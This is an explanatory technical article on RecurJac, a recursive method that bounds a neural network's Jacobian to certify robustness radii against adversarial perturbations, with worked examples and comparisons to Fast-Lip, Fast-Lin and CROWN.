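# RecurJac: recursive Jacobian bounds for certifying neural network robustness

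## Why bounding a network's derivatives certifies its robustness

RecurJac is an algorithm that computes lower and upper limits on each of a neural network's partial derivatives, which hold for every input in a chosen region. These limits bound how sharply the network's outputs can change as its input changes, and so give a distance within which no change to the input can alter the network's prediction. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh introduced the method in a 2018 preprint, *RecurJac*, and published it at AAAI, an artificial-intelligence conference, in July 2019.

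### Adversarial examples and proofs

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values, computes one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a wrong class scores highest. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives this fragility as a reason to certify trained networks, since people now use them in safety-critical settings.

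An obvious way to test a network's robustness is to attack it with an optimiser that searches for a harmful perturbation. If the attack succeeds, the perturbation can be inspected and proves that the network is vulnerable. A failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because the optimiser tries a few of the infinitely many images around the original, and a better optimiser might have found a harmful one. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs, has the same problem. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) class it as an empirical defence, meaning one without a formal guarantee.

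Every input has a shortest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. Each successful attack gives an upper limit on its length, and a certificate proves a lower limit, called the *certified radius*. Finding the exact length is possible in principle, but Zhang and colleagues note that the solvers can take hours to days, so they and many others settle for a good lower limit.

### Networks, margins and Lipschitz constants

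The networks in question alternate two operations. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases, then applies a simple nonlinear function, the *activation function*, to every resulting number separately. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. With $H$ layers, input $x$ and activation function $\sigma$,

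$$h^{(0)} = x, \qquad h^{(l)} = \sigma\big(W^{(l)}h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\big), \qquad f(x) = W^{(H)}h^{(H-1)} + b^{(H)}.$$

The last layer has no activation function, and its outputs are the class scores. The *margin* between the predicted class $y$ and another class $j$ is $f_y(x) - f_j(x)$. Ignoring ties, a perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged exactly when all these margins stay positive.

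So the question becomes how fast a margin can shrink. A *Lipschitz constant* answers it. A number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for a function $g$ on some region if

$$|g(u) - g(v)| \le L\,\|u - v\| \quad \text{for all } u, v \text{ in the region.}$$

The constant is *global* when the region is the whole input space and *local* when the region is smaller, typically a ball of radius $R$ around one input. The double bars denote a chosen measure of distance, commonly Euclidean distance or the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel. If 40 is a valid constant then so is 50, but 40 is better because it is tighter.

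### The certificate

Suppose $L_j$ is a valid Lipschitz constant for the margin over class $j$, inside the ball of radius $R$ around $x$. Then the prediction at $x + \Delta$ is still $y$ for every perturbation $\Delta$ with

$$\|\Delta\| < \min\Big\{R,\ \min_{j \ne y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{L_j}\Big\}.$$

Zhang and colleagues take this lemma from earlier work by Hein and Andriushchenko and by Weng and colleagues. A perturbation shorter than $R$ stays inside the ball, where $L_j$ holds, so the margin over $j$ can drop by at most $L_j\|\Delta\|$. If that is less than the original margin, class $j$ still scores below the predicted class. The inner minimum ensures this for every other class.

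Suppose the margin is 2 and the constant $L = 40$ is valid in a ball of radius $R = 0.1$. The ratio $2/40 = 0.05$ is below $R$, so the certified radius is 0.05. If a better method proves $L = 20$ on the same ball, the certified radius doubles to 0.1 for the same network. Lowering $L$ to 10 raises the ratio to 0.2, but the certified radius stays at 0.1 because the constant is valid only inside the ball. Certifying a larger radius requires choosing a larger $R$ and bounding the margin's rate of change again, and the constant may well be larger over that ball.

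With more than two classes, a class other than the runner-up can set the radius. A class that trails by 3 but has $L_j = 100$ limits the radius to $3/100 = 0.03$, which is smaller than the limit from the runner-up in the example.

It is better to bound each margin directly. Subtracting row $j$ of the last weight matrix from row $y$ gives a network whose only output is the margin, and any method for bounding networks applies to it. Luo and colleagues state a version of the certificate that uses one constant for the whole vector of scores. That version needs an extra factor in the denominator ($\sqrt{2}$ for Euclidean distance, 2 for $\ell_\infty$), so its radius is never larger than the one from direct margin bounds when both use the best possible constants.

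### From Lipschitz constants to derivatives

The *Jacobian* of a network is the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. For a single output, such as a margin, it has one row, the gradient. The change in the margin from $x$ to $x + \Delta$ is the integral of its slope along the straight line between them, so a bound on the slope throughout the ball also bounds the change. For $\ell_\infty$ distance, the relevant slope bound is the largest sum of absolute partial derivatives anywhere in the ball. Bounding each entry of the Jacobian over the whole ball and adding up the largest possible absolute values therefore gives a valid $L$.

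ReLU has a kink at zero, where it has no derivative. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved that the link between slopes and Lipschitz constants still holds if one replaces the derivative at a kink with the set of all averages of nearby derivatives. They also showed that software can compute the wrong slope at a kink. The function $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch computes a slope of 2 at zero because it sets ReLU's derivative there to 0.

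Away from the kinks, the chain rule gives the Jacobian as a product:

$$\nabla f(x) = W^{(H)}\,\Sigma^{(H-1)}\,W^{(H-1)} \cdots W^{(2)}\,\Sigma^{(1)}\,W^{(1)}.$$

Each $\Sigma^{(l)}$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the derivatives of layer $l$'s activation functions at the current input. For ReLU, the entry is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for a neuron that is off. The weight matrices do not depend on $x$, so all uncertainty about the Jacobian comes from the diagonal matrices. If we knew whether each neuron was on or off throughout the ball, the Jacobian would be a constant matrix that we could compute by multiplication. RecurJac reduces the effect of the neurons whose state remains uncertain.

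A toy margin with one input and two hidden neurons shows the structure:

$$g(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1).$$

The network's derivative is $3s_1 - 2s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are 0 or 1. The slope is 0 for negative $x$, 3 between 0 and 1, and 1 beyond that. The combination $s_1 = 0, s_2 = 1$, with slope $-2$, never occurs, because any input that turns on the second neuron also turns on the first. A method that treats the neurons as independent still allows for it.

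### Two cheap estimates

The simplest way to estimate $L$ is to sample points in the ball, compute the gradient at each, and keep the largest. This can underestimate $L$ but never overestimate it, so the certified radius may be too large. In the toy example, the margin is 4 at $x = 2$ and falls to zero at $x = 0$, a distance of 2. If we draw ten random points from the ball of radius 3, there is about a one in six chance that none lands in the steep stretch between 0 and 1. The estimate is then $L = 1$, and the formula gives a "certified" radius of 3, which is false. With the correct $L = 3$, it gives $4/3$, which is valid but smaller than the true distance.

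In one dimension, taking more samples soon finds the steep region. But an image has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the steep region may occupy a tiny fraction of the ball, so even many samples can miss it. Weng and colleagues' CLEVER method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the true maximum from the sampled gradients. This estimate is often closer, but Luo and colleagues state that it provides no formal certificate.

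The other estimate that takes little computation is the *norm-product bound*. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a product of matrices cannot stretch a vector by more than the product of their norms. ReLU's diagonal matrices never stretch a vector, so multiplying the norms of all the weight matrices gives a global Lipschitz constant, valid for every input. In the toy case, the Euclidean norms give $\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{13} \approx 5.1$, and the certified radius at $x = 2$ falls from 1.33 to 0.78.

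That gap is small because the toy network has only two layers. The bound is exact only if, at every layer, the direction that one matrix stretches most is mapped onto the direction that the next matrix stretches most, and no neuron in between switches off any part of it. Each mismatch loosens the bound by another factor. Luo and colleagues reproduce a calculation by Virmaux and Scaman for an idealised case in which these directions are random and independent. The bound is then too large by roughly a factor of $\pi$ for every layer after the first, or about 97 for five layers. The layers of a trained network are not independent, so this figure is only a guide to how the looseness compounds. The norm product also does not depend on $R$, so it is no tighter for a tiny ball than for the whole input space, even though most neurons may be unable to switch within the tiny ball.

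Jordan and Dimakis compared both estimates with exact values on a small network that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Sampling was about 42 percent too low on average, and the norm product was about 213 percent too high.

### Why exact answers are costly

A network with 60 hidden neurons has $2^{60}$ on-off patterns, about a billion billion, which is too many to try one by one. Most never occur, but the number that can occur still grows very quickly with the input dimension and the depth. Jordan and Dimakis got their exact values by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Good solvers avoid most of the enumeration, and the computation for the digit network, which has 60 hidden neurons, took 69 seconds on average. The worst-case running time is still exponential, and they did not expect the method to scale to large image classifiers.

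Better engineering is unlikely to remove the obstacle. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the global Euclidean constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so a fast general algorithm would also solve many problems widely believed to have none. Froese and colleagues extended this to the other usual distances. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) points out that those proofs need output weights of both signs, which left open whether the problem is easier for more restricted networks. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana largely ruled this out in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026). They proved the Euclidean problem NP-complete, both on the unit ball and globally, for networks with one hidden layer and every output weight equal to 1. Froese and colleagues do give a polynomial-time algorithm for the $\ell_1$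 distance, the sum of the absolute changes, but only for ReLU networks whose output is a convex function of the input, and ordinary classifiers are not of this kind.

A certificate needs only a decent upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but Jordan and Dimakis proved that even approximating the constant is hard in general. They assume the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm solves the logic problem 3SAT in less than exponential time. Under that assumption, for networks with $d$ inputs and for both $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ distance, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of order $d^{1-c}$ of the true Lipschitz constant, however small the constant $c > 0$. The approximation factor that such an algorithm can guarantee must therefore grow almost in proportion to the number of inputs.

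The proof turns a graph into a network. Each vertex becomes an input and gets a neuron that switches on only when that input is close to $+1$ and all its neighbours' inputs are close to $-1$. Every neuron that is on adds exactly 1 to the largest achievable gradient norm. The Lipschitz constant for $\ell_\infty$ distance then equals the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them, which is known to be hard even to approximate. The proof covers the whole input space, but the steepest points all lie in the cube with coordinates between $-1$ and $+1$, so the local version of the problem on that cube is just as hard. Froese and colleagues report the stronger result that, for networks of three or more layers, approximating the Lipschitz constant within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

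RecurJac runs in polynomial time and always returns a valid bound $L$. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, then for every such method there are networks on which its bound exceeds the smallest valid one by a factor close to the number of inputs. These are worst cases, though, and the networks in the proof are built to encode graph problems. A trained classifier may be far easier to bound, and the theorem doesn't rule out one polynomial-time method being much tighter than another on networks used in practice.

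## How the recursive algorithm works

RecurJac works through the chain-rule product from the output back towards the input. It treats one output at a time, so let that output be a single margin, and let $G^{(l)}$ be the row of its derivatives with respect to $h^{(l)}$, the outputs of layer $l$. Then

$$G^{(H-1)} = W^{(H)}, \qquad G^{(l-1)} = G^{(l)}\,\Sigma^{(l)}\,W^{(l)},$$

and $G^{(0)}$ is the Jacobian. At each step the algorithm computes two rows of constants, $L^{(l)}$ and $U^{(l)}$, with $L^{(l)} \le G^{(l)} \le U^{(l)}$ entry by entry at every point of the ball.

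The obvious way to compute these bounds is interval arithmetic, which replaces each uncertain number with an interval, then multiplies and adds the intervals. The resulting bounds are valid, but Zhang and colleagues describe them as very loose. They tighten the bounds by returning to the exact expression for an entry of $G^{(l)}$ whenever the entry's interval determines its sign.

### Derivative ranges

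RecurJac takes pre-activation bounds as input. For each hidden neuron $r$, the bounds $z_r^{\min}$ and $z_r^{\max}$ enclose the value entering its activation function for every input in the ball. Any sound method can supply them. Zhang and colleagues use CROWN, which encloses each activation function between two straight lines and passes these lines through the layers. RecurJac never revises the pre-activation bounds, so any slack in them carries over into the Jacobian bounds.

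Each pair of pre-activation bounds gives a range $[a_r, b_r]$ for the neuron's derivative:

| Activation | $z_r^{\max} \le 0$ | $z_r^{\min} \ge 0$ | Both signs possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | $[0, 1]$ |
| Leaky ReLU, slope $\alpha$ below zero | $\alpha$ | 1 | $[\alpha, 1]$ |
| Sigmoid, tanh, arctan | $[\sigma'(z_r^{\min}), \sigma'(z_r^{\max})]$ | $[\sigma'(z_r^{\max}), \sigma'(z_r^{\min})]$ | $[\sigma'(\max\{-z_r^{\min}, z_r^{\max}\}), \sigma'(0)]$ |

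The slope of a sigmoid-type function is largest at zero and decreases symmetrically on either side. Over any interval, the slope is therefore largest at the point nearest zero and smallest at the point farthest from it. For example, if the input to a sigmoid neuron lies between $-1$ and 2, its derivative lies between about 0.105 and 0.25. A ReLU neuron whose input cannot change sign has a derivative of exactly 0 or 1, but the derivative of a sigmoid neuron can nearly always take a range of values.

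The method assumes first that the activation function $\sigma$ is continuous, and differentiable except on a negligible set of points, and second that there is a constant $C$ with $0 \le \sigma'(z) \le C$ wherever the derivative exists. The algorithm needs the lower limit of 0 because it infers the sign of each term in a sum from the factors other than $\sigma'$. Zhang and colleagues say the second assumption covers all common activation functions. It covers the ones in the table, but GELU and SiLU, which many transformers use, decrease for some inputs, so the formulas below do not apply to them as they stand.

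Convolutions, average pooling and (once training is over) batch normalisation are linear, so they fit into the weight matrices. Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several neurons' values, is not linear and doesn't act on one neuron at a time. Zhang and colleagues rewrite it with ReLUs:

$$\max(h_1, h_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-h_2).$$

The last two terms add up to $h_2$, which is split in two because every value in a layer has to pass through the activation function. One weight matrix forms $h_1 - h_2$, $h_2$ and $-h_2$, and the next adds their activations with weights 1, 1 and $-1$. For a 2×2 pooling window, the same method gives the maximum of each pair and then the maximum of the two results. The number of extra layers needed to pool over $n$ neurons is proportional to $\log n$, and each extra layer can loosen the bounds.

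### The last two layers

The row $G^{(H-1)}$ is just the last weight matrix, so its bounds are exact. One layer further back,

$$G^{(H-2)}_k = \sum_r W^{(H)}_r\, s_r\, W^{(H-1)}_{r,k}, \qquad a_r \le s_r \le b_r,$$

where $s_r$ is the derivative of neuron $r$ in layer $H-1$. Both weights are known constants. The upper bound takes $s_r = b_r$ wherever their product is positive and $s_r = a_r$ wherever it is negative, and the lower bound does the reverse. For two-layer ReLU networks this gives the same result as Fast-Lip, the earlier Jacobian-bounding algorithm that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*.

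These bounds are exact if every derivative can vary independently within its range, but in a real network the derivatives depend on one another. For the earlier toy margin, with slope $3s_1 - 2s_2$, the rule bounds the slope by $[-2, 3]$ when both neurons are unstable, though the slope is never below 0.

### Earlier layers: the sign split

For any earlier layer, the sum has the same shape,

$$G^{(l-1)}_k = \sum_r G^{(l)}_r\, s_r\, W^{(l)}_{r,k},$$

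but $G^{(l)}_r$ is now uncertain too. It lies between the constants $L^{(l)}_r$ and $U^{(l)}_r$ from the previous step. The entries $G^{(l)}_1, G^{(l)}_2, \dots$ all depend on the same neurons in later layers, and interval arithmetic ignores this. It may set a later neuron to "on" in one term and "off" in the next. RecurJac avoids some of these contradictions by splitting the sum according to whether the sign of $G^{(l)}_r$ can change within the ball.

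**If the sign can change**, so that $L^{(l)}_r < 0 < U^{(l)}_r$, the algorithm settles for an interval bound. The term is most extreme when $s_r$ is as large as possible, so it lies between

$$b_r \min\{L^{(l)}_r W^{(l)}_{r,k},\; U^{(l)}_r W^{(l)}_{r,k}\} \quad\text{and}\quad b_r \max\{L^{(l)}_r W^{(l)}_{r,k},\; U^{(l)}_r W^{(l)}_{r,k}\}.$$

If $G^{(l)}_r$ is in $[-3, 2]$, $s_r$ is in $[0, 1]$ and the weight is 2, the term lies in $[-6, 4]$. The bounds $-6$ and $4$ are constants that no longer depend on the later neurons. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* that RecurJac bounds this term with an interval even when neuron $r$ is always on, although the term is then a linear function of $G^{(l)}_r$.

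**If the sign cannot change**, the sign of $G^{(l)}_r W^{(l)}_{r,k}$ is the same at every point of the ball, and this determines the worst value of $s_r$. For the upper bound it is

$$c_{r,k} = \begin{cases} b_r & \text{if } G^{(l)}_r W^{(l)}_{r,k} \ge 0,\\ a_r & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and for the lower bound the two cases swap. The neuron's derivative is now a constant. Instead of replacing $G^{(l)}_r$ with its interval, the algorithm expands it by the chain rule as $\sum_i G^{(l+1)}_i s_i W^{(l+1)}_{i,r}$, where $i$ runs over the neurons of layer $l+1$. Changing the order of summation collects all the constants in one matrix:

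$$\widehat W_{i,k} = \sum_{r \text{ with constant sign}} W^{(l+1)}_{i,r}\; c_{r,k}\; W^{(l)}_{r,k}.$$

The sum of the known-sign terms is then at most entry $k$ of $G^{(l+1)}\,\Sigma^{(l+1)}\,\widehat W$. The lower bound uses a matrix $\check W$ of the same form with its own values of $c_{r,k}$. The worst derivative for a neuron can differ between columns and between the two bounds, which is not a problem because each column of each matrix is used for a separate bound.

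Let $\underline{I}$ and $\overline{I}$ be the lower and upper totals of the interval terms. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues is that, for every input in the ball,

$$\underline{I} + G^{(l+1)}\,\Sigma^{(l+1)}\,\check W \;\le\; G^{(l-1)} \;\le\; \overline{I} + G^{(l+1)}\,\Sigma^{(l+1)}\,\widehat W.$$

The product on each side has the same form as the original problem, but with one layer fewer and a merged matrix in place of $W^{(l+1)}$. The algorithm can therefore bound it the same way. It splits layer $l+1$ by sign, merges again, and continues until only the last two layers remain. The bound from merging is never looser than the interval bound for the same neurons, but the two can be equal, for instance when only one neuron has a constant sign.

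In the pseudocode, the procedure `bound` returns a lower or upper bound on $G^{(l)}\Sigma^{(l)}V$, depending on `side`. The symbol ∘ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two matrices.

```
bound(l, V, side):
    if l = H-1:
        return the sign rule for W(H) and V
    K    = neurons r in layer l with L(l)[r] >= 0 or U(l)[r] <= 0
    rest = interval bound over the neurons outside K
    C    = worst derivative for each r in K and each column of V
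    V'   = W(l+1)[:, K] times (C ∘ V)[K, :]
    return rest + bound(l+1, V', side)

L(H-1) = U(H-1) = W(H)
for l = H-1 down to 1:
    L(l-1) = bound(l, W(l), lower)
    U(l-1) = bound(l, W(l), upper)
```

The loop has to run from the last layer to the first because each sign split needs the bounds for all later layers. The split tightens the bounds more when the input ball is small. As the ball grows, more neurons become unstable and the intervals widen, so fewer entries keep a constant sign. If none do, RecurJac reduces to plain interval arithmetic for that layer.

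### A worked network

Take

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 6), \quad h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x + 3), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x + 3),$$

with $x$ between $-1$ and 1. An output layer with weight 1 puts this in the standard form with $H = 3$. The first-layer pre-activations lie in $[1, 5]$ and $[2, 4]$, so both neurons are always on. Their sum is $x + 6$, so $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on this interval. The last neuron is unstable, and the true slope is 0 or 1.

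Let $s$ be the derivative of the last neuron. The derivatives of $f$ with respect to $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both $s$, with the interval $[0, 1]$. Since $h_1$ has slope 2 and $h_2$ has slope $-1$, backward interval arithmetic bounds the slope of $f$ by

$$2 \cdot [0, 1] - 1 \cdot [0, 1] = [-1, 2].$$

It reaches 2 by taking $s = 1$ in the first term and $s = 0$ in the second, though both terms involve the same neuron.

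RecurJac uses the interval $[0, 1]$ only to conclude that neither derivative can be negative. It fixes both first-layer derivatives at 1 and merges the weights: $1 \cdot 1 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 \cdot (-1) = 1$. This leaves one unstable neuron with an incoming weight of 1, so the slope is $1 \cdot s$, which lies in $[0, 1]$. This bound is exact and lowers the Lipschitz constant from 2 to 1.

Widening the input range to $[-2, 2]$ makes the first neuron unstable as well. For the upper bound, RecurJac sets its derivative to 1, so the merged weight is again $2 - 1 = 1$ and the bound is 1. For the lower bound, it sets the derivative to 0, so the merged weight is $0 - 1 = -1$ and the bound is $-1$. RecurJac therefore gives $[-1, 1]$, while interval arithmetic still gives $[-1, 2]$ and the true range is still $[0, 1]$. A slope of $-1$ would require the first neuron to be off and the last one on. But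 the first neuron is off only for $x$ below $-1.5$, where $h_2$ is at most 5, too small to turn on the last neuron. Merging does not rule out this combination because it treats the two neurons' states as independent. Here the error does not affect the Lipschitz constant, which depends only on absolute values and remains 1.

### From entries to a Lipschitz constant

Once the loop reaches the input, the absolute value of each Jacobian entry is at most $M_k = \max\{|L^{(0)}_k|, |U^{(0)}_k|\}$. For a single margin, a valid Lipschitz constant is the sum of these bounds for $\ell_\infty$ distance, the square root of the sum of their squares for Euclidean distance, and the largest of them for $\ell_1$ distance. For several outputs, Zhang and colleagues prove that the $\ell_p$ operator norm of the Jacobian is at most that of the matrix $M$ for every $p \ge 1$.

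This step also loosens the bound, since the entries may not all reach their extremes at the same input. Even with one hidden layer, finding the largest sum of absolute derivatives exactly is NP-hard, though bounding any single entry requires only the sign rule above.

For $\ell_\infty$ distance, one more call to the recursion recovers part of the loss. If entry $k$ has a constant sign $t_k = \pm 1$, its absolute value is $t_k G^{(0)}_k$, which involves no absolute value any more. The sum over all such entries is

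$$\sum_k t_k G^{(0)}_k = G^{(1)}\,\Sigma^{(1)}\,\hat w, \qquad \hat w_r = \sum_k t_k W^{(1)}_{r,k}.$$

This sum has the form the procedure already handles, with a one-column matrix in place of $W^{(1)}$, so `bound(1, ŵ, upper)` gives an upper bound on the whole sum at once. Each entry whose sign can change still contributes $M_k$.

For example, a margin with two inputs might have the derivatives $2 + s$ and $2 - s$, where $s$ is the derivative of an unstable ReLU and lies between 0 and 1. Adding their separate maxima, 3 and 2, gives a Lipschitz constant of 5. Both derivatives are always positive, so the refinement bounds their sum directly. The $s$ terms cancel in that sum, which gives a constant of 4.

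Zhang and colleagues also tighten the certificate itself. The basic version applies one constant, valid for the whole ball, to every part of the path from the original input. Near the centre, the constant for a smaller ball is enough. If $L(t)$ is the constant for the ball of radius $t$, the margin can change by at most

$$\int_0^R L(t)\,dt \;\le\; R\,L(R)$$

within radius $R$. The algorithm cuts the radius into slices and uses for each slice the constant at its outer edge, which keeps the total a valid upper bound. Suppose the constant is 10 up to radius 0.05 and 40 from there to 0.1, and the margin is 2. The basic certificate gives a radius of 0.05 whether $R$ is 0.05 or 0.1. With the integral, the first part of the path uses up 0.5 of the margin and the remaining 1.5 lasts for another 0.0375, so the certified radius is 0.0875. The price is one run of RecurJac per slice, and Zhang and colleagues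 used 30 slices in their robustness experiments.

### Backward and forward versions

The chain-rule product can also run the other way. Transposing it gives

$$(\nabla f)^{T} = W^{(1)T}\,\Sigma^{(1)}\,W^{(2)T} \cdots \Sigma^{(H-1)}\,W^{(H)T},$$

which has the same form with the layers in reverse order. The same algorithm then starts at the first layer and bounds the derivatives of each successive layer with respect to the input. There is a good reason to try this. Pre-activation bounds get looser with depth, so the forward version begins where the derivative ranges are narrowest and more signs are likely to be constant. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, its final bounds were typically a little tighter.

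The drawback of the forward version is the number of runs it needs. The merged matrices depend on which derivatives have a constant sign, and this differs from output to output, so the algorithm needs a separate run for each output. Transposition swaps the network's inputs and outputs, so the forward version needs a run for each input. The backward version needs nine runs to bound all nine margins of a ten-class classifier, while the forward version needs 784 for a 28×28 greyscale image and 3,072 for a 32×32 colour image. The forward version also has to store bounds for every pair of a neuron and an input. Zhang and colleagues tried a variant that starts after the first layer, which replaces the input dimension in these matrices with the width of the first hidden layer. They recommend the backward version for image classifiers.

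### Counting the operations

Zhang and colleagues state that for a network with $H$ layers, RecurJac takes at most $H$ times as much computation as Fast-Lip. In their published pseudocode, every call makes two further calls, one with $\check W$ and one with $\widehat W$. The call with $\check W$ only has to return a lower bound, which in turn requires only a lower bound from the next layer, and the same holds for upper bounds. The calls therefore form two chains that never branch, provided that the implementation skips the unused bound, as the `side` argument in the pseudocode above does. If every call computed both bounds, the number of calls would double at each level and reach 256 at the deepest level of a ten-layer network.

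Each chain visits every later layer at most once, and the main loop starts a pair of chains at each layer. Fast-Lip makes a single pass through the network, which runs forwards in Weng and colleagues' listing. Each step of that pass multiplies a weight matrix by a matrix with one column per input. A RecurJac merge is the same kind of multiplication, with one column for each neuron (or input) of the layer where the chain's derivatives end. If no hidden layer is wider than the input, a chain takes no more computation than a Fast-Lip pass, up to a small constant factor. There are fewer than $H$ pairs of chains, and most are shorter than a full pass, so when the layers have similar widths, the total computation is closer to that of $H/2$ full-length pairs than $H$.

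RecurJac's speed relative to Fast-Lip depends on the direction in which Fast-Lip runs. Weng and colleagues note that Fast-Lip can also run backwards from the output, which takes less computation for a classifier. For a single margin, it then multiplies a row by a matrix at each step, whereas RecurJac still multiplies two matrices, and the ratio of RecurJac's computation to Fast-Lip's grows with the width of the layers as well as the depth. Both algorithms also need pre-activation bounds first, and the time spent on this shared step narrows the relative gap in total running time.

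## How RecurJac relates to Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN

RecurJac and Fast-Lip certify a prediction by bounding derivatives, which limits how fast a margin can change. Fast-Lin and CROWN bound the margin itself, without derivatives, and certify a ball's radius by proving that the margin stays positive throughout the ball. The four algorithms are closely related, and Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh co-authored the papers on all four. Weng and colleagues introduced Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip together, both for ReLU networks only. CROWN then improved on Fast-Lin and RecurJac on Fast-Lip, and both newer methods also handle other activation functions.

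### Bounding the margin directly

Without activation functions, a network would be a linear function, and its minimum over a ball would have a simple formula. Fast-Lin and CROWN therefore enclose each activation function between two straight lines. Suppose the pre-activation $z$ of an unstable ReLU neuron lies between $-p$ and $q$, with $p$ and $q$ both positive. Fast-Lin uses the parallel lines

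$$\frac{q}{p+q}\,z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{q}{p+q}\,(z+p).$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph and is the tightest linear upper bound on the interval. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. Stable neurons need no approximation, because ReLU equals either $z$ throughout the interval or 0 throughout it.

To bound the margin from below, the method starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces a neuron by its lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and by its upper line if the coefficient is negative. At the input, this leaves a linear function $c \cdot x + d$ that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. For a ball of radius $R$ around $x_0$ in $\ell_\infty$ distance, the minimum of this function is

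$$c \cdot x_0 + d - R \sum_k |c_k|.$$

If the minimum is positive, the method certifies the radius $R$. The lines depend on pre-activation bounds, which the method computes with the same procedure by treating each hidden neuron as if it were the output, starting with the first layer. Because the bounds change with $R$, a binary search finds the largest radius the method can certify.

The toy margin $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ at $x = 2$ shows the steps. For $R = 1.5$, the input lies between 0.5 and 3.5, so the first neuron is always on. The second neuron's pre-activation lies between $-0.5$ and 2.5. Its coefficient is negative, so the method uses the upper line, $\tfrac{5}{6}(x - 0.5)$, and the margin is at least

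$$3x - \tfrac{5}{3}(x - 0.5) = \tfrac{4}{3}x + \tfrac{5}{6}.$$

The minimum is 1.5, at $x = 0.5$, which certifies the radius 1.5. Larger radii also pass, up to the true distance of 2.

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, keeps Fast-Lin's upper line but allows any lower line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The area between this line and the ReLU graph is

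$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-\alpha)\,q^2 + \alpha\,p^2\big],$$

which is smallest at one of the two extremes. CROWN therefore takes $\alpha = 1$ if $q \ge p$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise. If $z$ lies between $-3$ and 1, for example, Fast-Lin's lower line has slope $1/4$ and leaves an area of 1.5. CROWN's lower line is flat and leaves an area of 0.5. A neuron that is mostly off gets the line for "off", and a neuron that is mostly on gets the line for "on".

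A smaller area between the bounding lines at every neuron usually gives a better final bound, but not always. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x/2$ has a minimum of 0 for $x$ between $-1$ and 1. Fast-Lin bounds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ from below by $x/2$, which cancels the second term and gives the exact minimum. CROWN uses $x$ as the lower line, which gives a bound of $-1/2$.

Separate slopes also let CROWN handle curved activation functions. For positive inputs, the sigmoid and tanh curves bend downwards, so a tangent bounds them from above and the line joining the curve's points at the ends of the interval bounds them from below. For negative inputs, the tangent is the lower bound and the joining line is the upper bound. If the input can have either sign, the upper line meets the curve at the left end of the interval and is tangent to it on the positive side, while the lower line meets it at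 the right end and is tangent to it on the negative side.

### Bounding the derivatives

Fast-Lip computes an interval for each derivative, one layer at a time. In the forward direction, let $D_i$ be the derivative of neuron $i$'s pre-activation with respect to one input pixel. The corresponding derivative for neuron $j$ in the next layer is

$$\sum_i W_{j,i}\, s_i\, D_i,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if neuron $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. Given an interval for each $D_i$, Fast-Lip multiplies it by the weight. If neuron $i$ is unstable, Fast-Lip extends the resulting interval to include 0, and if the neuron is always off, it drops the term. Adding up the lower ends and the upper ends gives the interval for neuron $j$.

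Fast-Lip passes only these intervals to the next layer, so it has the weakness of interval arithmetic that RecurJac's sign split reduces. On the first worked network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 6)$, running Fast-Lip backwards gives $[-1, 2]$, while RecurJac gives $[0, 1]$.

Both derivative methods take their pre-activation bounds from the direct methods. Fast-Lip, as published, uses Fast-Lin's bounds, and RecurJac usually uses CROWN's, so running RecurJac usually means running most of CROWN first. One more CROWN pass, from the margin back to the input, then gives a direct certificate for the same ball. If the two methods certify different radii, both are valid and the user can keep the larger one.

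Direct bounds on the margin and bounds on its derivative use the pre-activation bounds differently. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input lies between $-10$ and 0.01. Its output cannot exceed 0.01, so it hardly affects a direct bound on the margin. But its derivative can be 0 or 1, and a derivative bound must allow for 1 just as it would for an input between $-10$ and 10. Fast-Lip becomes too pessimistic as depth grows, which Weng and colleagues attribute to the last layers, where many neurons may be unstable, meaning that their inputs could be positive or negative.

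### From derivative bounds to a radius

To apply the integral certificate to a margin $g$, RecurJac looks for the largest $R$ with

$$\int_0^R L(t)\,dt < g(x_0),$$

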